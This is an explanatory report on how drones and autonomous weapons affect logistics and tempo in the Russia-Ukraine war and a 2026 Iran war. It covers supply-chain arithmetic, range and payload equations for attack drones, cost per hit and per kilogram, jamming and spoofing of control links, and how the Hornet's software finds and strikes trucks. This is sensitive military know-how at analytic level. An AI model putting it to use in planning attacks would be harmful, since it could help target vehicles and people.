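# How drones and autonomous weapons change the logistics and tempo of conventional war

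## What do logistics and tempo mean in war, and which drones affect them?

Military logistics is moving and storing what a force needs to fight: fuel, ammunition, food, spare parts and people. Armies have always attacked each other's supplies. For most of the last century, they used artillery near the front and aircraft or missiles further back, and a lone truck 50 kilometers from the fighting was seldom worth attacking. Drones (aircraft, ground vehicles and boats with no one aboard) have changed that in the war Russia began with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both sides now send cheap flying drones after single vehicles, at times more than 100 kilometers behind the front. Drones also played a large part in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

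How much such attacks hurt an army depends on where its supplies pile up, how far they still have to travel and how soon the troops need them.

### From the factory to the trench

The Russian supply system is a good example because outsiders have described it in detail. *Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War* (Schwartz, Fink and colleagues, 2023), a study from the American research organization CNA, describes how the system is supposed to work.

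Russian artillery shells leave the factory or arsenal by train, because neither Russia's road transport nor its transport aircraft can move heavy loads on the scale of a large war. The train stops at a railhead, the last point where crews can unload it, and the shells go into a fixed depot nearby. Trucks carry them from there to a field depot behind the fighting brigades. Russian doctrine puts the field depot 35 to 50 kilometers from the front, or as little as 20 when the army is advancing. The brigade's supply troops then drive the shells to the units that will fire them.

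Fuel follows a similar route. Trains bring it to central depots that hold about twelve days' supply, and tanker trucks carry it to mobile filling stations 20 to 40 kilometers behind the front, where combat vehicles refuel. Fuel and lubricants typically make up half the weight of everything delivered to frontline units. Once an army has held new ground for a few days, its engineers can lay a field pipeline so that it needs fewer tankers.

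The last leg of supply, to the infantryman in a trench, has no standard form and may be made by truck, by pickup or by a man with a pack. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army's Use of Donkeys in Ukraine Underscores a Staggering Equipment Shortage* (2025) relays a Russian military blogger's report that troops near the city of Pokrovsk had to march 18 kilometers because they had lost so many vehicles. This is one blogger's account of one sector, but it suggests how short of vehicles the end of the supply chain can get.

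Supplies are most concentrated at the railhead. Alex Vershinin, a US Army officer who modeled supply professionally, described the work there in *Feeding the Bear* (War on the Rocks, 2021), three months before the invasion. Crews receive the cargo, sort it, repackage it for particular units and stack the surplus on the ground. Setting up a new site takes one to three days. One lucky hit on the stacks can cause an explosion that slows a whole division. Schwartz and colleagues add that Russian depots are short of loading machinery, so soldiers move much of the ammunition by hand, which keeps it in one place longer.

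Beyond the railhead, supplies are divided among many trucks. Vershinin estimates that the Russian guns at Grozny, in the Chechen wars, fired up to 4,000 shells a day and needed 50 trucks to supply them, or about 80 shells per truck. An expensive missile is better used on a depot, if one is in range, than on a truck carrying 80 shells. Ukraine's first major success against Russian supply came from striking depots in 2022, mainly with HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, and owed little to attack drones. The Russians moved the depots back and scattered their stocks nearer the front. This slowed resupply, which Schwartz and colleagues judge took away much of Russia's advantage in firepower. Cheap drones make individual trucks and small stocks worth attacking too.

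Moving a depot back has a price that simple arithmetic can show. Vershinin calls it "beer math". He gives a truck twelve working hours a day, an hour to load, an hour to unload and a road speed of 45 miles per hour. For a depot *d* miles from the troops:

trips per day = 12 ÷ (2 + 2*d*/45), rounded down

At 45 miles (72 kilometers) the truck makes three trips, at 90 miles two, and at 180 miles only one. An army with just enough trucks for 45 miles therefore loses a third of its deliveries at 90 miles and two thirds at 180, even if the enemy hits no trucks. These figures assume decent, undamaged roads, so in a war they are more likely to overestimate deliveries than underestimate them.

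Ukraine also relies on its railways, including for moving military aid. They carry more than 63 percent of the country's freight, according to Ukrainian state statistics cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). The institute is a Washington research group that maps the war daily from open sources. It also advocates more Western support for Ukraine, so its optimistic forecasts call for some caution.

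### Tempo, interdiction and operational maneuver

Tempo is how fast a force acts, recovers and acts again, compared with its enemy. US Army doctrine, quoted in The Company Leader's *Understanding the Tempo of Reconnaissance* (2019), defines it as a rate and rhythm of operations "with respect to the enemy". If an attacker needs five days after each assault to bring up shells and fresh troops, and the defender needs three to dig a new line, the attacker may win every assault and still never break through. Coroalles (1988), in *Fighting in the Medium of Time*, a US Army study of Soviet methods, wrote that high-tempo operations are meant to defeat the enemy mainly in time, by striking faster than it can respond.

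Interdiction means attacking supplies and reinforcements before they reach the fighting. *Interdiction and Deep Operations* (Aftergood, 2016) reproduces the American military's formula, which is to "divert, disrupt, delay, or destroy" enemy forces before they can be of use. A convoy that has to wait for nightfall or take a longer road has been interdicted even if every truck arrives, so counts of destroyed vehicles understate the effect. Battlefield air interdiction is interdiction from the air that aims to influence a battle already under way or about to start. The Institute for the Study of War applies the term to strikes up to roughly 100 to 120 kilometers behind the front, on roads, railways, bridges, ammunition depots, command posts and places where troops assemble.

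Both armies in Ukraine have sought operational maneuver. The U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0*, describes it as placing forces and resources at the critical place in time to gain an advantage. In practice that means moving large forces fast and far enough to collapse a section of the enemy's front. The opposite is positional war, which the Institute for the Study of War's *Positional Warfare in Alexander Svechin's Strategy* describes as having fairly static lines and regular combat that moves them very little. The institute assesses that neither side in Ukraine has been capable of operational maneuver since late 2023.

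### Why attackers usually need more

An attacking army burns more fuel and breaks more equipment, and its supplies must travel farther with every kilometer it gains. In the 1991 Gulf War, two American corps needed 14,000 tons of ammunition and 4.5 million gallons (about 17 million liters) of fuel a day, according to the U.S. Army's *Combat Service Support*, a chapter of the same manual. A defender stays near its depots or falls back toward them. Vershinin notes that a Russian brigade on the defensive can draw supplies straight from the railhead, while one that attacks beyond its railways depends on trucks and soon reaches the limits calculated above. Even the U.S. Army had to pause its advance through Iraq in 2003 because it ran short of supplies and trucks, according to Modern War Institute's *Russia's Logistical Problems May Slow Down Russia's Advance*.

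Attackers need more fuel, spare parts and transport than defenders, but not as reliably more ammunition. According to the American manual, a defender can expect to use less fuel than an attacker but more ammunition, and ammunition gets first priority on his transport. Similarly, the Russian army normally puts shells ahead of fuel but reverses the order when it advances. A defender is also vulnerable to interdiction even when his depots are close, because a garrison that depends on two or three roads can starve if the enemy watches all of them.

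### Drones by reach

The simplest way to sort flying drones is by how far behind the front they strike, because that distance determines which part of the supply chain they hit.

First-person-view (FPV) drones, small and cheap attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, operate nearest the front. Together with reconnaissance drones, they create what soldiers call the kill zone, the belt in which any visible movement is dangerous. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) put its depth at 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line in May 2026. The zone covers the whole last leg of the journey to the front, whether by pickup truck or on foot, for both supplies and the infantry relieving a tired unit. It also covers the preferred location for a field depot during an advance under Russian doctrine, 20 kilometers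 back.

Mid-range drones operate in the zone behind that. They usually strike the cargo trucks, fuel tankers, locomotives and field depots that link the railhead to the brigade. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), from the Singapore institute RSIS, gives the Ukrainian definition of their range as 30 to 200 kilometers, while Task & Purpose's *Ukraine is shredding Russian supply lines. The US should pay attention* describes strikes at 30 to 180. Ukraine has also tested launching one model from a weather balloon, which would extend its range to about 300 kilometers, so 300 is a fair outer limit for the class. Until 2026 Ukraine had few drones of this kind. David Axe, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, says Ukraine had FPVs for the infantry and long-range drones for targets inside Russia, but had neglected the supply zone in between.

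Long-range one-way attack drones carry a warhead hundreds of kilometers or more and are destroyed when they hit. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, and Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2. Ukraine uses drones of this class against refineries, factories and air bases, so they can hit the start of the supply chain, before fuel or shells are loaded onto trains. They also help the shorter-range campaign indirectly. Task & Purpose reports that strikes on refineries have made Russia pull scarce air defenses back from the front.

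The classes overlap in use. A long-range drone can hit a nearby target. On January 27, 2026, three Shaheds struck a passenger train about 49 kilometers from the front in Kharkiv Oblast and killed at least five people. A short-range drone can reach farther if a larger drone carries it part of the way or if its pilot controls it by satellite.

Ground robots are uncrewed vehicles that mostly carry food and ammunition over the last few kilometers to forward positions and bring the wounded back. Large multi-rotor drones, built as bombers, also drop supplies to cut-off positions. Both became so important to Ukrainian troops in 2025 that Russian drone crews specifically targeted them.

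Sea drones, which are small explosive boats, threaten ports and the ships that use or guard them. *Ukraine and the Problem of Restoring Maneuver in Contemporary War* (Kagan, Kagan and colleagues, 2024) notes that sea drones have destroyed major warships in port and at sea, and counts this among the new developments of the war in Ukraine.

People fly most of these machines. An FPV drone has a pilot, and so do most mid-range drones for most of their flight. The basic Shahed has no pilot, but it follows a course to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Autonomy tends to be partial. For instance, software can recognize a truck and keep the drone on it after jamming has cut the radio link. The Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses heavily against trucks, has such software. In May 2026, Russian military bloggers worried that Ukraine might automate the Hornet fully within six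 to twelve months, which implies that they did not think the drone was fully autonomous yet.

### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

Most of the dates from 2025 on follow the Institute for the Study of War.

- February 2022: Russia invades Ukraine on several axes, and many of its units outrun their supplies.
- Summer 2022: Ukraine fires HIMARS rockets at Russian depots, and Russia moves them back.
- November 2023: General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, describes the war as positional.
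- Early 2025: Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, starts systematic attacks on Ukrainian supply vehicles during the fighting in Russia's Kursk Oblast.
- Summer and fall 2025: Russian drones deny Ukrainian vehicles key roads around Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole.
- January 2026: Russian drones with Starlink satellite terminals hit vehicles on the E-50 highway, well beyond normal FPV range.
- February 1, 2026: SpaceX, which runs Starlink, cuts off Russian forces in Ukraine.
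- March and April 2026: Ukrainian drones hit at least ten freight trains and rail fuel tankers, mostly in occupied Luhansk Oblast.
- April 2026: Russia loses a net 116 square kilometers; RSIS dates its first monthly net loss in years to May.
- May 2026: Ukrainian drones attack trucks on the coastal highway to Crimea, over 160 kilometers from the front.
- May 27, 2026: Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announces a "logistics lockdown", in Gwara Media's *Ukrainian mid-range, frontline drone attacks limit Russian logistics, ISW reports* (2026).
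- June 2026: Russia reroutes convoys and fuel runs short in Crimea, according to CEPA.
- During 2026: Iran fights a war with the United States and Israel.

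## How do range, payload and price limit a disposable drone?

FPVs, mid-range drones and long-range drones differ in range mainly because their designers divide the takeoff weight differently and store energy in different forms. These choices also largely determine the size of the warhead and the drone's price.

### Why distance costs payload

An aircraft works against drag all the way to its target, and the energy for that comes out of its battery or fuel tank. Hepperle, in *Electric Flight*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, derives the greatest possible range of a battery-powered aircraft in level flight:

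range = energy per kg of battery × efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio × battery's share of total weight ÷ *g*

Efficiency is the fraction of the battery's energy that pushes the aircraft forward, after losses in the motor and propeller. The lift-to-drag ratio is the weight the wings carry per unit of drag. At a ratio of 8, an 8-kilogram aircraft needs a push equal to the weight of 1 kilogram. The last term, *g*, is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 meters per second squared.

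Suppose a battery stores 720 kilojoules per kilogram (200 watt-hours), about what Embry-Riddle's *Electric Propulsion*, an aeronautics textbook chapter, gives for complete battery packs. With an efficiency of 0.6, a lift-to-drag ratio of 8 and a battery that makes up 30 percent of the weight:

720,000 × 0.6 × 8 × 0.3 ÷ 9.81 ≈ 106,000 meters, or 106 kilometers

This figure assumes still air, no climb, no detours and a fully drained battery, so a real aircraft with these values would fall short of it.

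For a given total weight, a heavier warhead means a lighter battery. If the aircraft in the example weighs 15 kilograms, replacing one kilogram of battery with one kilogram of explosive shortens its range by about 23 kilometers. If the structure and motor take up a third of the weight, the aircraft can fly at most 235 kilometers, even with no warhead.

The Hornet's range fits the formula fairly well. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), drawing on Russian studies of wreckage, puts the drone's takeoff weight at about 15 kilograms, including 5 for the bare aircraft and up to 5 for the payload. That leaves about a third of the weight for the battery, which gives a calculated range of 117 kilometers. Russian analysts estimated 130 to 145, and Ukraine has used the drone up to 160 kilometers from the front. A lighter warhead or a better wing would explain the difference.

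A disposable drone can fly much farther than one that must return, because it can use its whole battery on the outward trip and needs no reserve for landing. Hepperle calculates that a small airliner converted to batteries would fly 202 kilometers on a full charge, but only 50 if it had to keep half an hour of flying time in reserve.

Fuel extends range far more. A kilogram of gasoline or jet fuel holds about 50 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery. Piston engines waste most of it, but according to Embry-Riddle they deliver 4.2 kilowatt-hours to the propeller shaft per kilogram of fuel, while a battery and motor deliver 0.225 per kilogram of battery. The aircraft also gets lighter as it burns fuel, whereas a battery's weight stays the same as it drains. Hepperle's version of the equation for fuel accounts for this by replacing the share of weight *f* with ln(1/(1 − *f*)), which turns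 0.30 into 0.36. If a small engine and its propeller convert a fifth of the fuel's energy into thrust, the example aircraft would fly roughly 2,500 kilometers instead of 106.

Electric motors still suit short distances because they are light, simple and quiet. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 investigation reprinted by Modern Ghana, quotes Russian military bloggers who complain that the Hornet arrives too quietly for soldiers to react.

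Fuel-burning drones face the same choice between distance and payload. The FP-1, made by the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, flies up to 2,700 kilometers and carries up to 60 kilograms, while the company's FP-2 carries up to 200 kilograms but flies only 700 kilometers (Rozouvan, 2026, *Fire Point's FP-1, FP-2, FP-5 UAVs ...*). These are the company's maximum figures, and each drone may not reach its maximum range with its maximum payload. Fire Point's Flamingo cruise missile carries almost 1,150 kilograms over 3,000 kilometers, but it is a much bigger machine, with a payload that weighs more than five complete Shaheds.

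### Why slow flight matters

Hepperle's range equation has no speed term. A faster aircraft draws more power but for less time, so speed affects range only through drag and efficiency. A designer who wants a cheap long-range weapon can therefore use a small engine and accept slow flight.

A long flight gives a moving target time to get away. StrategyPage's *The Russian October Air Campaign In Ukraine* (2026) gives the Russian-built Shahed a speed of 180 kilometers per hour, so it needs 2 hours and 47 minutes to cover 500 kilometers. In that time, a truck moving at 72 kilometers per hour, the speed used in Vershinin's supply arithmetic, could drive 200 kilometers. Even the Flamingo, at 950 kilometers per hour, would need 32 minutes, in which the truck could drive 38 kilometers. Coordinates entered before launch are therefore good enough for hitting a refinery or a parked aircraft but almost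 useless against a vehicle on the road.

A drone that hunts vehicles has to find them after it arrives. The Hornet follows roads at low altitude until its pilot or software picks out a target. Because it cruises at only 100 to 120 km/h, it is slow to catch a moving vehicle. It gains on a truck driving away at 72 km/h by at most 48 km/h, although it can reach 200 km/h in its final dive.

### What the weapons carry and cost

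| Weapon | Range | Warhead | Price per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard FPV drone | up to about 30 km | about 1 kg | several hundred dollars |
| Hornet mid-range drone | 160 km in recorded use; over 200 km reported later | up to 4.5 kg | about $6,000 |
| Shahed-136 / Geran-2 | about 2,000 km | about 50 kg | $20,000 to $80,000 |
| LUCAS | about 800 km | about 18 kg (40 lb) | $10,000 to $55,000 |
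| Storm Shadow cruise missile | over 250 km | about 450 kg | about $2 million |

These figures vary in quality. The FPV's payload is inferred from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian company unveils new mid-range drone designed to exhaust Russian air defenses*. The company advertises seven times the payload and twice the range of a standard FPV, and similar models carry 5 to 8 kilograms up to 50 kilometers for around $1,000. CEPA reports that a Ukrainian government adviser has claimed an FPV hit at 102 kilometers, which would be far outside the normal range. The FPV's price and the whole Storm Shadow row are commonly quoted round numbers and deserve less trust than the rest.

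The Hornet costs $6,000 according to Modern Ghana, while a German analyst cited by Shumlianskyi estimates less than €5,000. The longer range figure comes from an unnamed defense source in Rozouvan (2026), *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. A Ukrainian competitor, the W100, carries up to 4 kilograms and starts at 200,000 hryvnias (roughly $4,400), according to LB.ua (2026).

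The Shahed's price is the most disputed. According to leaked documents described by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, Russia first paid Iran more than $370,000 per drone, or about $193,000 each in an order of 6,000. Ukrainian military intelligence later put Russia's own production cost at about $70,000. The British institute RUSI estimated $80,000 in 2024, according to Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran*. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses $35,000, the midpoint between the lowest estimate and a popular figure of $50,000. The Kyiv Independent attributes part of the spread to when Russia acquired the drone and whether the estimate counts its purchase price or the cost of replacing it. A calculation that uses a single Shahed price instead of a range may therefore mislead.

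### The Shahed and its American copy

The Shahed-136 is a delta-winged propeller aircraft with a piston engine, about 3.5 meters long and 2.5 meters across. It steers by satellite navigation, backed by sensors that estimate its position when jamming cuts off the signal. Russia bought the right to build the drone in a $1.75 billion deal. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces how two Russian factories have altered it since.

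Some changes to the Shahed simplify it, since it flies only once. In October 2024, Ukrainians examined a downed Shahed whose engine had no starter. Some Russian versions are more destructive because they carry a warhead of about 90 kilograms instead of 50. On a drone that weighs about 200 kilograms, the extra 40 kilograms must either replace fuel or raise the takeoff weight, and both shorten the range.

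LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is an American drone that engineers reportedly derived from a captured Shahed. The US military first used it in combat on February 28, 2026, against Iran. Its warhead weighs about a third as much as a Shahed's, and its range is less than half as long. Aerospace America gives the typical explosive load as 18 kilograms and the price as about $35,000. The range and price come from a Pentagon fact sheet that FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported in March.

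The manufacturer, SpektreWorks, has published no detailed specifications for LUCAS, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. For the FLM 136, the target drone on which LUCAS is probably based, it lists a range of 648 kilometers, a cruising speed of 101 kilometers per hour and a flight time of six hours. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop during the war that production was "in the dozens". The lower end of LUCAS's price range will remain mostly unproven until factories build the drone by the thousand.

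### The cost of a hit

A cheap weapon that seldom arrives can be expensive to use. The simplest correction is:

cost per hit = price ÷ share of launches that hit

If a $55,000 drone, at the top of the LUCAS price range, hits 20 percent of the time, each hit costs $275,000. A $2 million missile that hits 80 percent of the time costs $2.5 million per hit, about nine times as much.

Measured figures give the Shahed a smaller cost advantage. The CSIS cost study used Ukrainian air force reports on more than 14,700 one-way attack drones that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024. About 90 percent failed to reach their targets, mostly because of Ukrainian defenses, so Russia spent roughly $350,000 per target struck. Russia's most economical missile was probably the Kh-22, an air-launched cruise missile that got through 94.6 percent of the time and cost around $1 million per target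 struck. The drone therefore cost about a third as much per target, but at $100,000 per drone it would have had no advantage. The air force data also include decoys, cheaper drones meant to distract the defenders, so the armed drones may have reached their targets more than 10 percent of the time.

By October 2025, the share of drones that hit had risen to nearly 20 percent, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*. If the price per drone stayed the same, the cost per hit fell by half, to $175,000.

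Average hit rates hide large differences from one day to the next. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that in some very large attacks deep into Ukraine, only 5 percent of drones hit, or 8 percent excluding decoys. On days with 100 to 200 drones, 40 to 50 percent hit, or 70 to 80 percent excluding decoys. Counting only armed drones, at $35,000 each, a hit costs about $440,000 in those very large attacks and $50,000 or less on the days with 100 to 200 drones.

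These swings also weaken a common argument for cheap salvos. Ten LUCAS drones at $55,000 each cost $550,000. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of hitting, at least one would hit 89 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a single $2 million missile. But drones in one attack face the same weather, jamming and alert gunners, so they tend to fail together. The true chance of at least one hit is therefore below 89 percent, and in bad conditions it may be much lower.

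There is less public evidence on mid-range drones. A Russian Telegram channel that specializes in Ukrainian drones credited the Hornet with a success rate "above 80%", according to Modern Ghana. A Russian channel has little reason to exaggerate the success of a Ukrainian drone, but it published no count to support the figure. Shumlianskyi mentions misses in which the automatic dive failed to allow for small obstacles. Even at a 20 percent hit rate, a $6,000 Hornet would cost only $30,000 per hit.

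### The cost of a kilogram delivered

Cost per hit treats an 18-kilogram charge and a 450-kilogram charge as equal. Dividing it by the weight of the warhead can reverse the ranking:

| Illustrative case | Cost per hit | Warhead | Cost per kg delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCAS at $55,000, 20% hit | $275,000 | 18 kg | about $15,300 |
| LUCAS at $10,000, 20% hit | $50,000 | 18 kg | about $2,800 |
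| Shahed at $35,000, 20% hit | $175,000 | 50 kg | $3,500 |
| Missile at $2 million, 80% hit | $2.5 million | 450 kg | about $5,600 |

The expensive LUCAS costs nearly three times as much per kilogram as the missile. At the same hit rate, it would have to cost less than $20,000 to deliver explosives more cheaply. The Shahed costs less per kilogram than the missile because its warhead is larger and the price in this row is low. At $80,000, it would also cost more per kilogram than the missile.

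The CSIS cost study found that missiles have a clear advantage in cost per kilogram of payload. The Kh-22 carries about 1,000 kilograms and costs $1 million per target, or about $1,000 per kilogram. The Shahed costs $350,000 per target, or about $7,000 per kilogram.

Neither measure fully reflects the damage done. Twenty-five LUCAS hits deliver as much explosive as one Storm Shadow, but spread it over 25 places. That may be better against a field of fuel tanks, but all 25 hits may do little more than damage the surface of thick concrete.

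### Wind, cloud and cold

Headwinds reduce the range of slow aircraft most. In still air, the FLM 136 covers about 606 kilometers in six hours at its cruising speed. A steady headwind of 30 kilometers per hour cuts that distance to 426 kilometers, a loss of 30 percent. The same wind slows a missile flying at 950 kilometers per hour by about 3 percent.

The effect of fog and low cloud on a drone depends on how it finds its target. A basic Shahed can fly to fixed coordinates without seeing anything. The Hornet relies on cameras that typically pick up a target at 300 to 500 meters, so thick fog can hide a truck from it. Cold also hampers electric drones, because a battery's usable energy depends partly on temperature.

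There is some evidence that bad weather can slow a whole drone campaign. UK Defence Journal's *UK intelligence says Russia increased drone strike tempo* (2026) quotes a British assessment that Russian launches fell from about 5,100 in December 2025 to 4,400 in January 2026, "almost certainly" because of poorer weather. A short pause in attacks on energy targets from January 28 may explain a little of the drop. In the first half of February, Russia launched about 190 drones a day, up from 140 in January.

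### When a better drone is worth its price

More range, better guidance and protection from jamming all make a drone more expensive or leave less weight for its warhead. The W100's manufacturer, for example, offers a secure radio link or a satellite connection, and some LUCAS drones carry Starlink terminals. A fiber-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone makes its control link immune to jamming, but it adds weight. A Ukrainian specialist cited by the Institute for the Study of War noted that fitting one to Russia's Molniya attack drone would mean a smaller warhead and a shorter range.

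An upgrade lowers the cost per hit only if it raises the hit rate by a larger factor than the price. Adding $20,000 of equipment to a $35,000 drone that hits 20 percent of the time pays off if the new hit rate exceeds about 31 percent. This explains why Russia keeps adding equipment to the Shahed, whose main attraction is its low price. The drone's original anti-jamming antenna had four elements and could resist three sources of interference. By 2025 some versions had 16 elements. CSIS describes these upgrades as responses to each improvement in Ukrainian jamming, so part of the extra spending only kept the hit rate from falling.

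Jet engines are a bigger risk. The first Russian-built jet version, the Geran-3, reached about 480 kilometers per hour, twice the top speed of the propeller version, but the old airframe was too weak for hard turns at that speed, so Russia had to design new airframes and rebuild its production lines around them. In one week of late November 2026, Ukraine's General Staff reported shooting down 77 percent of jet Shaheds and neutralizing 91 percent of other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). If every drone that escaped had hit, a jet would be worth about two and a half times the price of a propeller drone with the same warhead. That probably overstates the jets' value, since some that were not shot down may have crashed or lost their way. A month earlier, Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones*, had reported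 a much lower interception rate for the newest delta-winged model, so the value of speed also depends on how quickly the defender adapts.

### Which targets suit a cheap drone

Cheap drones work best against soft, numerous, spread-out targets such as trucks, radars, fuel tanks, parked aircraft and electrical equipment. A small charge can disable these, and a miss wastes only a cheap drone. Lorin Selby, a retired American admiral, told Aerospace America that LUCAS would be sent after "the radar protecting the bunker, or the fuel depot", while other weapons would be used on the hardened bunker itself. The Hornet's 4.5-kilogram payload is enough to destroy a truck or a lightly armored vehicle.

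Missiles are better suited to strong structures that require a heavy warhead in one place, such as bunkers and the main supports of large bridges, and to targets that must be hit within minutes. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* also assigns missiles to airfields, command posts and rail junctions, although drones can damage the exposed parts of all three. It favors drones for repeated strikes because they can attack every night and keep repair crews under pressure, even when most of them fail to arrive.

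Rozouvan's source said in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. At $6,000 each, they would have cost about $60 million, the price of 30 Storm Shadows.

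## How autonomous are these weapons, and what does autonomy change?

The Hornet owes much of its success against trucks to software. Whether that software makes it an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 uses the term for any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that many decades-old weapons meet this definition, including landmines and missiles that home in on radars. A drone that flies 150 kilometers and recognizes a truck without help does not meet it if a person still has to approve the attack. It is more useful to ask which tasks the software performs and what happens when the drone loses contact with its pilot.

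### Control links and jamming

Electronic warfare means jamming or deceiving the signals that drones use for control and navigation. Its effect depends on how the drone gets its instructions:

| Control method | What limits its reach | Effect of electronic warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Horizon, hills and buildings | Jamming can cut off the pilot |
| Fiber-optic cable | Length and weight of the cable | None on the control link |
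| Satellite link | Battery or fuel; access to the satellite service | Jamming can cut off the pilot |
| Pre-programmed route | Battery or fuel | Jamming or false satellite signals can send the drone off course |
| Onboard software | Battery or fuel; what the cameras can see | None on steering by camera |

Most FPVs use radio, which needs a clear line between antenna and drone, according to The EurAsian Times. Over flat ground, the maximum range in kilometers is about 3.57 × (√*a* + √*b*), where *a* and *b* are the heights of the antenna and the drone in meters. An antenna on a 10-meter mast can reach a drone 47 kilometers away if the drone is flying at a height of 100 meters, but only 19 kilometers away if it has dropped to 5 meters. The pilot may lose the video during the final dive even if nobody is jamming the signal. Jamming makes this worse, and Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak who served with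 a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, called standard FPVs "highly susceptible" to it, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

Controlling a drone through a fiber-optic cable prevents jamming but limits the drone's range to the length of the cable. Russia uses such drones against supply routes near Kostyantynivka and Slovyansk, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

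Satellite links let operators control drones beyond the horizon. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes operators who fly mid-range drones from bunkers some distance from the launch site. *Ukraine's Drone War* (Kasapoğlu) credits the success of Ukraine's sea drones mainly to satellite links. But an enemy can jam the links, and the company that runs the satellites can cut off a user, as SpaceX did to Russian forces in February 2026.

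A drone on a pre-programmed route needs no pilot, though it may still need satellite signals to determine its position. A Russian security source quoted by Rozouvan said most Ukrainian drones that strike Russia fly this way, while some of those sent after high-value targets remain under active control. Spoofing, or sending a drone false position signals, can change its course. Russia reportedly does this to steer Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace, according to Kasapoğlu. In May 2026, two drones, probably Ukrainian, crossed from Russia into Latvia and crashed. One exploded at an oil storage site and damaged four empty tanks.

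Another way to get past the limits of radio is to launch small drones from a larger one, which can also relay their control signals. Euromaidan Press (2025) described Ukrainian carriers that held up to six FPVs and let them strike 40 kilometers behind Russian lines. A later carrier, the Gogol-M, can take two FPVs as far as 300 kilometers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv, we have a problem*. Its manufacturer puts the cost at $10,000 per mission. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Gerbera drones take new role as drone carriers, ISW says* (2026) reported that Russia had started using its Gerbera drones as carriers by February 2026. By September, however, Kryzhanivska wrote that carriers had "faded away" in Ukraine. One likely reason is that a $6,000 Hornet can fly 160 kilometers without a carrier.

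### What the software can do

| Task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navigating without satellite signals | In combat use on Ukrainian mid-range drones |
| Terminal guidance | In combat use on FPVs and mid-range drones |
| Recognizing possible targets | In combat use |
| Choosing a target with no person involved | Tested; claims of combat use are disputed or unconfirmed |
| Coordination among several drones | Early experiments |
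| Planning and carrying out a whole mission | Advertised; no confirmed combat use |

Terminal guidance is software on the drone that steers it to a chosen target over the last stretch of flight. In a version The Christian Science Monitor described in 2024, the pilot picks the target through the drone's camera. Steering to that target is much easier than deciding what to attack, because the software only has to track one object.

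There is less evidence that drones choose their own targets. The strongest candidate is the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian military intelligence described in 2025. According to Kasapoğlu, it appears designed to pick targets with onboard AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission alone, with Russia closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The first statement is safer because the V2U's design shows what its makers intended, not how well it chooses targets in battle.

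Ukraine may have tried the same thing earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, then found and killed Russian soldiers without human input. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. Outside the war, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target in a test, but it used a map that people had drawn.

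Drones form a swarm when they communicate and divide the work. A hundred drones launched at once are not a swarm if each has its own pilot or follows its own route. If ten drones each pick one of ten trucks at random, they will attack 6.5 different trucks on average, because some will pick the same one. Perfect coordination would raise that to ten without any improvement to the drones themselves. The Decoder, summarizing CSIS research, describes swarms as still in the early experimental stage. Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026) reports that Hornets appear to use a mesh radio network, in which each drone can relay signals for the others, but such a network does not by itself mean that they divide up targets.

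### How a Hornet finds and hits a truck

The crew launches the Hornet from a catapult with a route and a search area already stored on board. Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin says in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), a news story meant to debunk the drone's "smart AI", that the Hornet has no coordinates for its position and navigates only by its starting point, its direction and the distance it has to fly. Errors grow with distance, so if the drone misjudges its movement by 2 percent, it will be 2 kilometers off after 100 kilometers, which is enough to miss a road. To correct these errors, the software compares pictures from a downward-facing camera with stored maps, according to Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets*.

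Once the Hornet is over the road, its software compares the forward camera's images with a database of vehicle types. In one video, the software changed a target's label from "Unknown" to "Veh Arm" (armored vehicle) before the drone struck.

The pilot sees these labels on a screen and decides which target to attack, according to Shumlianskyi. From 300 to 500 meters away, the software can lock on and fly the rest of the attack alone. At the speeds reported for the Hornet, this final flight takes 5 to 18 seconds if the target is still.

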